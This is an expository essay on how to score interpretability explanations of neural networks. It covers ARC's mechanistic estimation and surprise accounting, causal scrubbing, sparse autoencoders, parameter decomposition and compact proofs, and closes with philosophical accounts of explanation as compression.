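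The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has confirmed only those 100 outputs and found no structural reason to expect the same from the other inputs. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

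ARC defends the principle by arguing that if a sample reveals a discrepancy too large to be chance, something must cause it. Take a circuit with 100 binary inputs that outputs 1 for 49% of them, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates share inputs, the explanation can include this, and the estimator can correct its calculation without running the circuit. Or perhaps only ten inputs affect the output, and the circuit just happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation identifies the ten inputs, and the estimator runs all 1,024 combinations. With time for only 512, it would do little better than sampling, which is why the general conjecture is only that the estimator can match sampling.

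An explanation could still meet the requirement just by stating the average output. ARC therefore splits the input in two and requires good estimates for a random choice of the first part, so that the explanation has to help with many different estimates. ARC does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true, as a verifier for compact proofs must. ARC argues that if training happened to select an unusually lucky network, there may be no short way to demonstrate this from the weights alone, and the estimator has to accept the explanation without proof. For practical use, ARC wants a second algorithm to build the explanation during training, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time.

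ARC expects that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and that only the estimator would use it. A good score would then show that an algorithm has exploited the network's structure, but not that any person understands it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with problems that contain no learned structure, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes the general method, which alternates between doing one step of a calculation exactly and simplifying the result before it becomes too large to handle.

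*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. The inputs follow independent normal distributions, and the task is to calculate the average output from the weights without running the network.

The calculation is simple for one layer. Each neuron receives a weighted sum of normal inputs, which is exactly normal with a mean of zero. If its standard deviation is s, the average after ReLU is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Later layers are harder because the neurons' outputs are no longer normal and depend on one another. The researchers summarise each layer by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means (order 1) and the variances and covariances (order 2). Cumulants of order 3 and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they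 measure how far a distribution is from normal.

1. Start with the known cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums, for which there is an exact formula.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function by the polynomial that fits it best for the neuron's estimated mean and variance, and calculate the new cumulants approximately.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

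Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the network. Raising K by one multiplies the work by about n and divides the squared error by about n. Sampling also takes about n times as much work to divide its squared error by n. However, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the best version of the algorithm reaches small enough errors faster than sampling by a factor of n, provided the depth is fixed, the network is wide enough, and the activation functions are polynomials.

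*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tests the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations, and with four layers 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Comparing by operation count also favours the method somewhat, because it often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC acknowledges the slower running time and attributes it to unoptimised code.

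The results for rare events are the most relevant to ARC's purpose. The researchers changed the last layer of four-layer networks so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise. The average output was therefore a small probability. Using computation equivalent to 5,695 random runs, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,700.

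These networks have learned nothing, so they contain no algorithm to discover, and the result is mainly about how little compute it takes to calculate the effects of randomness. ARC compares it to the first step in a proof by induction, where the later steps are the training updates. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method would drop them. ARC expects that an explanation would have to include these cumulants, and that finding them will be much harder.

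### Deep networks and better sampling

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. AIcrowd scores each entry mainly by its squared error on random networks, within a fixed budget of operations. Entrants may use sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

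The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant reports spending most of their effort on an analytic method that turned out to be "the wrong branch", having misread a table and believed for some time that the method was winning. Their final entry drew random inputs and adjusted them to match the statistics of the true distribution. Its error was 2.2 times smaller than that of plain sampling with the same amount of computation. Such reports may not be typical, because most strong entries were never described publicly. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites an entrant who found 864 submissions better than their own among 1,405 graded ones, nearly all without a published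 description.

For the second phase, which closed to entries in October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which this change reduces from 1/8 to 1/64. The first phase shows that on deep networks, even random ones, people who were free to use the weights in any way still did best with refined sampling. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since someone may yet find a mechanistic method that works for deep networks.

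### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

Trained networks are harder still. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that methods with access to the weights beat plain sampling at estimating rare outputs of language models with one to four layers, but not all of these methods were mechanistic. To study the problem at the smallest possible scale, ARC released *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC defines an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, and counts the network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

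The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest has ten weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of these regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048, and ARC used this to calculate an error rate very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

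| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The method amounts to checking every region, which works only because there are six. In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the same approach would soon use more bits than the weights contain. ARC would not count that as understanding, and surprise accounting needs no separate rule to penalise such brute force.

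The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one.

ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. They then used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They still can't calculate the original network's accuracy from what they know, though many people would call their explanation a good one. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has untangled, and nobody has accounted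 for the errors in the approximations. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

### Who decides what counts as a coincidence

The figure of 40 bits depends on ARC's choice to count only facts about the particular network. ARC first rescaled the neurons to put the weights in a standard form, which added no bits because it works for any weights. This follows the same logic as leaving the general argument Q out of a proof's length.

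The number of bits needed to state a fact depends on how likely the fact was by default. Counting one bit for each pair of NOT positions in the circuit assumes that a wire has a NOT gate with probability 0.5. If only one wire in ten had a NOT gate, two wires would differ with probability 0.18. The eight pairs that differ would then take 2.47 bits each and the seven that match 0.29 bits each, for a total of 21.8 bits instead of 15. This would raise the total for the full explanation from 23 bits to 29.8. The bits of optimisation rise by the same amount if one counts them from the same default, so the two would still match. But the totals depend on the default, much as the length of a description depends on the language, so totals based on different defaults are not comparable. Networks have a natural default in the random weights from which training starts, which usually makes positive and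 negative weights equally likely.

ARC's count for the circuit also includes no bits for the idea of comparing each wire with its counterpart in the other half. Someone who tried a thousand such ideas would expect to find a ten-bit coincidence by luck, so a strict count would add about ten bits for the search.

The number of bits of optimisation is even less certain. ARC knows it for the circuit because its author built the circuit. For trained networks, ARC uses the size of the weights as an upper limit. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for the smallest network is 320 bits, eight times the 40 bits of surprise that ARC counted, which is too loose to settle whether the surprise matches the optimisation.

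Comparing squared error at equal compute avoids these choices, and ARC now uses it for most purposes. But the comparison needs a definition of "mechanistic", since otherwise sampling itself would count as an explanation. ARC hoped to replace the word with a purely formal property. Sampling N times gives a squared error proportional to 1/N, and the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, enough to make the sum finite. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum.

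Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. They checked it in the proof assistant Lean and concluded that the general conjecture is very likely false, although the property holds for several problems, including random logical formulas. They still believe the weaker matching sampling principle. The property is also too broad to define mechanistic estimates, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have it too, and they only run the network on evenly spread inputs, instead of random ones, and average the results. For now, ARC's researchers have to judge for themselves which estimates count as mechanistic.

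## What should be compressed: behaviour, weights or computation

Scores in bits and in proof steps both depend on what one chooses to compress. Hu and colleagues point out that interpretability methods explain different objects, and that researchers can use several methods together because they describe a network at different scales. But a score must be defined for one object, and the shortest description of that object may be a poor description of another.

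One candidate for compression is the network's behaviour, meaning the list of its outputs. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, this list has 16,777,216 entries of six bits each, or about 100 million bits. Given the rule "output the largest number", only the exceptions need to be recorded. A network that is right 99.92% of the time breaks the rule on about 13,400 sequences, and recording those sequences and the network's outputs for them takes roughly 240,000 bits.

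But the weights determine the same list. At 32 bits each, the 8,320 weights take about 266,000 bits, nearly the same as the rule with its exceptions. A score for describing behaviour would therefore be almost as high for the bare weights as for the rule, and neither explains how the network gets its answers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* adds that an explanation of behaviour alone has to be the same for two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms.

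### Counting the parts of a circuit

A researcher can explain the mechanism by describing a circuit inside the network, then count the circuit's parts. The count means little unless the circuit actually produces the network's behaviour, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a strict test of this. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. They then swap activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that a swap should make no difference, and check whether the behaviour changes.

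Suppose the hypothesis is that part A of a network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so when the network runs on one of them, the test can give A the activation it had on the other. Parts that don't matter under the hypothesis get their activations from a random input. The test makes many such swaps in the same run, and if the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

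Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether the parentheses in a sequence balance. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass all the important information to the output. The researchers then added details about how these heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Three heads matter, with details of two of them | 88% |
| Three heads matter, with details of the other one | 84% |
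| Three heads matter, with details of all three | 72% |

The researchers expected the drop in the last row, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to be wrong. In a second experiment, on attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text, a simple hypothesis kept only 35% of the performance. That share rose to 86% after they let information flow along more paths, which made the hypothesis more accurate but also longer.

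Used alone, this test would give vague explanations the highest scores. The hypothesis that the whole network is a single step, turning the input into the output, permits no swaps, so it keeps 100% of the performance. Gross's counterexample "I ran the model" gets the same score for the same reason. Rewarding small diagrams makes this worse, since a diagram with one step is also the smallest possible. Counting steps only works if there is a limit on how much each step may do.

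One such limit is to count the network's own components, such as neurons or attention heads. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to find small circuits that provably stay close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs. They distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 0, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The network adds these outputs. Components 2 and 3 cancel, and so do 4 and 5, so the result is x₂.

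| Sense of "minimal" | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

All four circuits give the right output for every input, but they don't all describe the same method. Component 1 copies x₂, while components 2 and 4 compute x₁ + (x₁ + x₂). The full network contains both, and deleting component 2 alone would change its output, which can't be inferred from the smallest circuit. Circuit size measures how few components are enough to produce the right output, which can be far fewer than the network depends on. Circuit size also depends on what the researcher counts as one component, which can be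 a single neuron or a whole attention head.

### Describing the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce a model's activations while keeping all but a few of its hidden units at zero. Each hidden unit stands for a feature, so a list of the active features and their strengths describes an activation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes judging these autoencoders by description length.

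Suppose an activation consists of 768 numbers at eight bits each, or 6,144 bits. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, it takes 14 bits to name a feature and perhaps eight more to give its strength. If 50 features are active, the description takes 1,100 bits. The dictionary takes another 100 million bits, but we count those only once, however many activations we describe. A fair score has to include them, because otherwise a dictionary with a separate feature for every data point would score well, since it would need only one active feature at a time, even though it captured no pattern.

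The score also has to include whatever the description loses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running series of posts, Bushnaq complains that the usual figures make what is lost look small. A reply gives an example in which replacing the real activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version raises a language model's loss from 2 to 3, and deleting them raises it to 13. By the usual formula, the autoencoder has "recovered" 91% of the loss, but going from 2 to 3 can undo most of a model's training. The best autoencoder Bushnaq knew of at the time had 16 million features and described one layer of GPT-4. With it in place, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

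He has another objection that would apply even to a perfect autoencoder. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, whose directions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants. Others use size, for houses and economies as well as animals. One can describe the activations with 1,000 animal features or with 50 attribute features:

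| Features | Connections to a circuit about elephants | Connections to a circuit about size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |

Using both sets together doesn't help. Each set already adds up to the whole activation, so one would have to halve both, and then every circuit would connect to all the features of the other kind.

Minimising the description length of the activations would favour features for animals over features for attributes. If one of a thousand animals is present at a time, naming it takes ten bits, while listing 50 attributes at eight bits each takes 400. But with animal features, every circuit that uses size needs a thousand connections.

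One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units in this example and the animals are only common combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that one could call the neurons the units of any network in the same sense, and that people who describe a network neuron by neuron don't get very far. He suggested splitting up the weights or the computation first, then reading the features off the directions each circuit uses.

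### Describing the weights in use

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights. A 2025 paper on an early version had "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length" in its title. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that overlap in the same space. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. Training has four aims:

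- The pieces, with the remainder, add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few pieces as possible for any one token.
- Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece does as little as possible.

The third aim rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. For each training input, one could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output and declare it the only piece that matters. Each description would then be one piece long, but the pieces would have nothing to do with the model's mechanism. Such a table fails the third aim because adding the pieces for other inputs, which supposedly don't matter, would change the output.

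The condition is much stricter than the one for the smallest circuit. If we apply it to the toy network for all inputs together, the first five of the six components are necessary, because removing any one of them alone changes the output, and we can remove only the sixth, which always outputs 0.

Nobody can try every combination of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most harmful one. This is close to a pessimal ablation, except that a search can miss the worst case. Both methods are also vulnerable to noise. Unused circuits each add a little interference, which usually cancels. An unrestricted search could remove the circuits whose interference is negative and keep those whose interference is positive, which would make a decomposition fail even if most people would accept it. When they evaluate a decomposition, the researchers therefore use one combination for a whole batch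 of inputs, so that the result doesn't depend on chance interference in a single input.

The method gives a much shorter description of what the model uses for one token, but not of the whole model. The finished decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token. A piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and a piece of an MLP matrix contains 3,840, so 205 pieces contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the original matrices, which have 28 million weights. All 10,000 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the original matrices.

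The shorter description also loses a lot of the model's performance. The last column of the table shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss as the description.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
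| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

These results are good compared with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which scored about 10% on this measure while replacing a single layer, although the two models may not be strictly comparable. However, the search for harmful combinations found sets of supposedly unneeded pieces that change the output drastically. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320.

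It is awkward to compare methods by the number of active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces of weight matrices with the features of transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a model's MLP layers. A piece and a feature contain different numbers of weights, so the researchers made the comparison under three definitions of an active part. Their method had the lower loss under all three, but it no longer had a clear lead when they trained all the methods for the same goal.

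### When low rank isn't simple

Bits matter for the fourth aim, which is that each piece does as little as possible. Low rank alone does not achieve this. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and each group of eight circuits adds up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could describe 64 separate jobs with eight pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in their results, where some pieces seemed to do two unrelated things depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative.

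Minimising the number of pieces per token doesn't separate the jobs, since the model would use at least one of the new pieces whenever it used the old one. The researchers therefore add a penalty of roughly N × log₂ N for a piece used N times, which grows slightly faster than N. A piece with 1,024 uses has a penalty of 1,024 × 10 = 10,240, but two pieces with 512 uses each have a total penalty of 2 × 512 × 9 = 9,216, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

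They justify the logarithm by asking how precisely one has to store each piece. With b bits per number, the rounding error is proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Each time the model uses the piece, this changes the output by an amount proportional to some power n of the error. The total change over N uses has to stay below a limit ε, so for some constant a,

N × a × 2⁻ⁿᵇ < ε, and therefore b > (log₂ N + log₂ a − log₂ ε) / n

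The number of bits has to rise with log₂ N. If n is 2, a piece needs one more bit per number each time its use increases fourfold. The argument assumes the output is equally sensitive to errors in every piece. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error.

They also concede that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy" for a short description of the computation, which is what they want. A list of the weights that matter for a token doesn't explain what the nonlinear layers do with them. The researchers drew graphs of how strongly the pieces influence one another, but calculating the model's output from such a graph still requires the model itself. Their penalty fixes one way in which rank fails to measure simplicity. They think rank may fail in other ways too, and they know of no general measure of how simple a piece's computation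 is.

The networks for modular addition show how much the two descriptions can differ. Three numbers per neuron describe their weights fairly well, but that description didn't make the layer quicker to check until Yip and colleagues recognised that the layer approximates an integral.

### Boxes, wires and bits

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* draws a network as a diagram of boxes, which compute things, and wires, which connect them. It defines the compositional description length of an explanation as a sum of three costs in bits:

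L = L(diagram) + L(contents of all the boxes) + L(interpretation)

The diagram and the contents of the boxes depend only on how one divides the network. The interpretation translates the boxes into terms that a person understands, so its length depends on the person. The combined length of all three is at least that of the shortest statement of the explanation, because anyone who has them can work the explanation out. Separately, to be faithful, the explanation must have enough detail to reconstruct what each box computes, within a set tolerance.

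This addresses the one-step hypothesis, because a single box takes few bits to draw but its contents take many. The paper's example is a small linear network with 64 input numbers that identifies which of two animals it has been given, and in which of two colours. Describing each weight uses eight bits, and describing each box or wire uses 16.

| How one divides the network | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
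|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour has its own path | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

According to the paper, the exact number of bits assigned to each part or weight matters less than the direction of the change. This holds for the change from the second row to the third, which saves both parts and weights. The comparison with the single box is less secure, because the single box would have the shortest description of the three if each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16.

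Fewer bits for the network don't guarantee a better explanation, since the new boxes may be harder to interpret. The total falls or stays the same exactly when

bits saved on the diagram and contents ≥ extra bits for the interpretation

The right-hand side is subjective and hard to measure, but the paper avoids having to measure it through its choice of code. If the code gives a shorter length only to divisions of the network that are no harder to interpret, the right-hand side is never positive, and every compression improves the explanation.

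The guarantee is valid, but one would have to know which divisions people find easier before writing a code that meets its condition. The paper proposes giving short codes to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures, in the hope that these are the ones people understand. The code in the worked example doesn't meet the condition.

The paper also notes that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so a formula that fits on one line counts as short even if it takes a year to evaluate.

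### A larger network with a shorter trace

Proof length counts the work of evaluating the formula. Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the computation trace over the whole dataset, which is different from finding the shortest description of the network. Filan doubted that the difference was large, because Gross's proofs replaced a full table with a rank-one table, or a network with a crosscoder, and both looked like ways of making the network smaller.

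Gross answered that a crosscoder has many more features than the network has dimensions. One could also make a network's hidden layer much wider and train it so that few neurons are active at a time. This decompresses the network but can still compress the trace, because each data point requires less work.

For example, a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights and takes a million multiplications per data point. Suppose a layer with 10,000 neurons can do the same job with 20 of them active. It has ten million weights for its inputs alone, but calculating the 20 active neurons takes only 20,000 multiplications. The saving depends on being able to confirm which 20 are active with little computation.

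A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for the internal vectors of all the layers, joined end to end, and it can easily have more weights than the layers it describes. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, and a crosscoder with F features has about 2dF weights for each layer, so the crosscoder is larger once F exceeds 6d. For the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, with a width of 768, the threshold is about 4,600 features.

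In March 2025, Gross described how to turn a crosscoder into a proof:

1. List the active features and their strengths for every token in the dataset.
2. Decode the features to the last layer and calculate the outputs from there. This gives the accuracy that the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
3. Decode the features to the first layer and measure how far the results are from the network's real starting vectors.
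4. Bound how much this initial error could grow on its way through the network.
5. Run the features through the network separately, and bound how much they interfere with one another.

Doing step 4 for each data point would save nothing compared with brute force. The saving comes from working feature by feature, which is safe only to the extent that features don't interact. Gross estimated that checking this takes

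(number of features)² × one forward pass

Brute force requires one forward pass, or run of the network, for every data point. The check therefore takes less compute than brute force only if the dataset has more points than the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, the break-even point is 100 million data points. With 16 million features, as in the GPT-4 autoencoder, it is 256 trillion.

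The square comes from checking features in pairs. A proof that considered each feature only once would have to treat every feature as if it were the strongest one present. If 100 features were active, 99 of them would count as errors at full strength. A proof that checks pairs can account for how much each feature adds compared with the strongest. Groups of three would give a tighter bound but a longer proof, so Gross wanted to use them only where pairs were not enough.

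So far, the advantage is theoretical, since the bound for the whole story-writing model is still vacuous.

Parameter decomposition offers a similar saving, with 205 of 10,000 pieces in use, but it doesn't yet shorten the trace either. The network that selects the 205 takes the model's activations from all layers as input, so one has to run the model first. A proof could include the selection as a hint. The proof would then have to show that the remaining pieces make no difference, and the search for harmful combinations found cases where they do.

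Measuring explanations against the trace also has a drawback, because the result depends on the size of the dataset. With 10,000 features, the pairwise check takes twice as much work as brute force on 50 million data points but a hundredth as much on ten billion. The crosscoder, the network and anyone's understanding of them are the same in both cases.

### The car and the engine

In another post, Bushnaq argues that it is too early to worry about the balance between an explanation's length and its accuracy. He says he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A blueprint of every plate and cable would be little use to the scholar, who first needs to know how a combustion engine works. Bushnaq would like the equivalent for language models, a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself without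 training anything.

Gross replied that the blueprint's length is the wrong one to consider. The blueprint corresponds to the list of weights, whereas the brute-force explanation is the trace of running the network on all its training data. For the car, this would be a frame-by-frame account of how every part moves. Someone who knew how a spark forms and that petrol ignites and expands could follow the account and would eventually believe that the car can move. They would then only have to fit the whole explanation into their head at once. Gross said that for neural networks we already have the building blocks, the arithmetic operations.

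In light of Gross's reply, the combustion engine looks like a case of compression. An engine repeats the same cycle thousands of times a minute, so someone who understands one cycle can replace most of the frames with a count of the repetitions. If language models work by a few such principles, then finding them should shorten the trace a great deal, and the two researchers want much the same thing. Another commenter doubted that such principles exist. They guessed that a program sketch of the kind Bushnaq wants would be mostly unilluminating, and that an illuminating account might be tremendously complex.

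Even if the principles exist, the two standards can disagree, because Bushnaq asks how any machine could do the job, while a proof has to cover one particular machine, including its faults. The network ARC built by hand to find the second-largest of ten numbers is the kind of thing Bushnaq asks for, but it didn't let ARC calculate the trained network's accuracy.

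## Whether a shorter account explains more

Bushnaq and Gross disagree about which account of a network to shorten, but both expect a good explanation to be much shorter than what it explains. Philosophers of science were defending that idea decades ago, and critics have objected to it for nearly as long.

### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked how a scientific explanation gives anyone understanding. He rejected the popular answer that it shows something was to be expected, because a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm without explaining it. He also rejected the popular answer that it reduces something unfamiliar to something familiar, because physics explains the reflection of light, which everyone has seen, by electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger. Most people are also familiar with refrigerators without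 understanding them.

Friedman's own answer starts from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Scientists had three separate facts about gases: how pressure, volume and temperature are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. All three follow from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, and the same laws also account for Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. If the theory explained only the first fact about gases, Friedman says, it would just replace one brute fact with another. He concludes that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as given, even though the behaviour of molecules may be as puzzling as the behaviour of gases was.

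This requires a way to count facts, since anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts the parts that one could accept on separate grounds. The evidence for Kepler's laws is separate from the evidence about gases, so joining them doesn't reduce the count. He admits that he can say little that is illuminating about what makes grounds separate. Counting the steps in a diagram of a network has the same problem.

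Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed the idea into a rival to the view that explaining something means deriving it from a general law. He counts patterns of argument instead of laws. For example, evolutionary biologists explain why related species share a trait by arguing that their common ancestors had it, that it is heritable, and that nothing happened to change it. They can reuse this pattern for any number of species and traits. On Kitcher's view, the best science derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Since "X, therefore X" is a single pattern that yields every conclusion, he also requires the patterns to be stringent, meaning that few arguments can fit them.

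Gross gave Filan an argument for expecting something similar in neural networks. If a network does well on inputs it never saw in training, he said, those inputs must differ from the training inputs only in ways that make no difference to the network. An explanation that identifies these differences can treat many inputs as one case, which shortens the proof. He expects language models to treat synonyms alike, for instance. If he is right, a short proof is a sign that someone has found what lets the network generalise. The argument doesn't cover anything the network has memorised.

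### From theories to people

Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression". He treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the observations, and measures the complexity of something by the size of the smallest program that calculates it. In his Scientific American article *The Limits of Reason*, he traces the idea to Leibniz. He argues that a theory as large as the data it explains is worthless, because even completely random data have a theory of that size.

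A note in The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin accepts too few kinds of description, because Kolmogorov designed the underlying measure to describe randomness. For a million coin tosses, "independent tosses of a fair coin" contains everything a scientist would want to know about the results, but a program that prints the exact results needs about a million bits. The two-part code avoids part of this problem by keeping the short hypothesis separate from the long list of results. A proof about a network can't separate out the noise in this way, because it has to account for any noise that could change an answer.

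Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context.

His main example is a student who memorised a long proof in logic for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and rebuilds the rest. Just after cramming, a student might be able to recite more facts about logic than the logician, but the logician understands more because they can work out so much from the little they remember.

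Wilkenfeld thinks compression improves understanding only if a person would actually use it to reconstruct the information. This excludes cases where someone notices a run of similar symbols in a proof, learns a quick rule for those, and memorises the rest. He also denies that someone understands much if they only know which button starts a program, because the program makes the predictions. A researcher who runs someone else's verifier and reads off "95%" is in much the same position. Wilkenfeld's account therefore supports using proof length to measure a person's understanding only if that person can work things out from the proof.

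### A choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language, but only up to a limit. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints x, and K_B(x) the same for language B. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for A written in language B. Putting this interpreter in front of any A program gives a B program with the same output, so K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for B written in A gives the corresponding bound with A and B swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and neither interpreter depends on x.

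Suppose each interpreter takes 10,000 bits. The choice of language then hardly matters for a file of eight billion bits, but it can reverse which of two short explanations is shorter. If two explanations of a small network take 2,000 and 3,000 bits in language A, the first could take up to 12,000 bits in language B, while the second could take only a few if B has a built-in command for that explanation's main idea. The theorem guarantees the order only if the lengths differ by more than both interpreters together, here 20,000 bits. All the weights of the network that finds the largest of four numbers take only 266,000 bits, and a useful explanation should be far shorter than that.

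Wilkenfeld replies that the choice of description language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. That helps with large bodies of data, but not with comparing two short explanations of one small network. A better reply is to choose the language before anyone proposes an explanation. The ranking of explanations would still depend on that choice, but nobody could pick a language to suit a favourite explanation.

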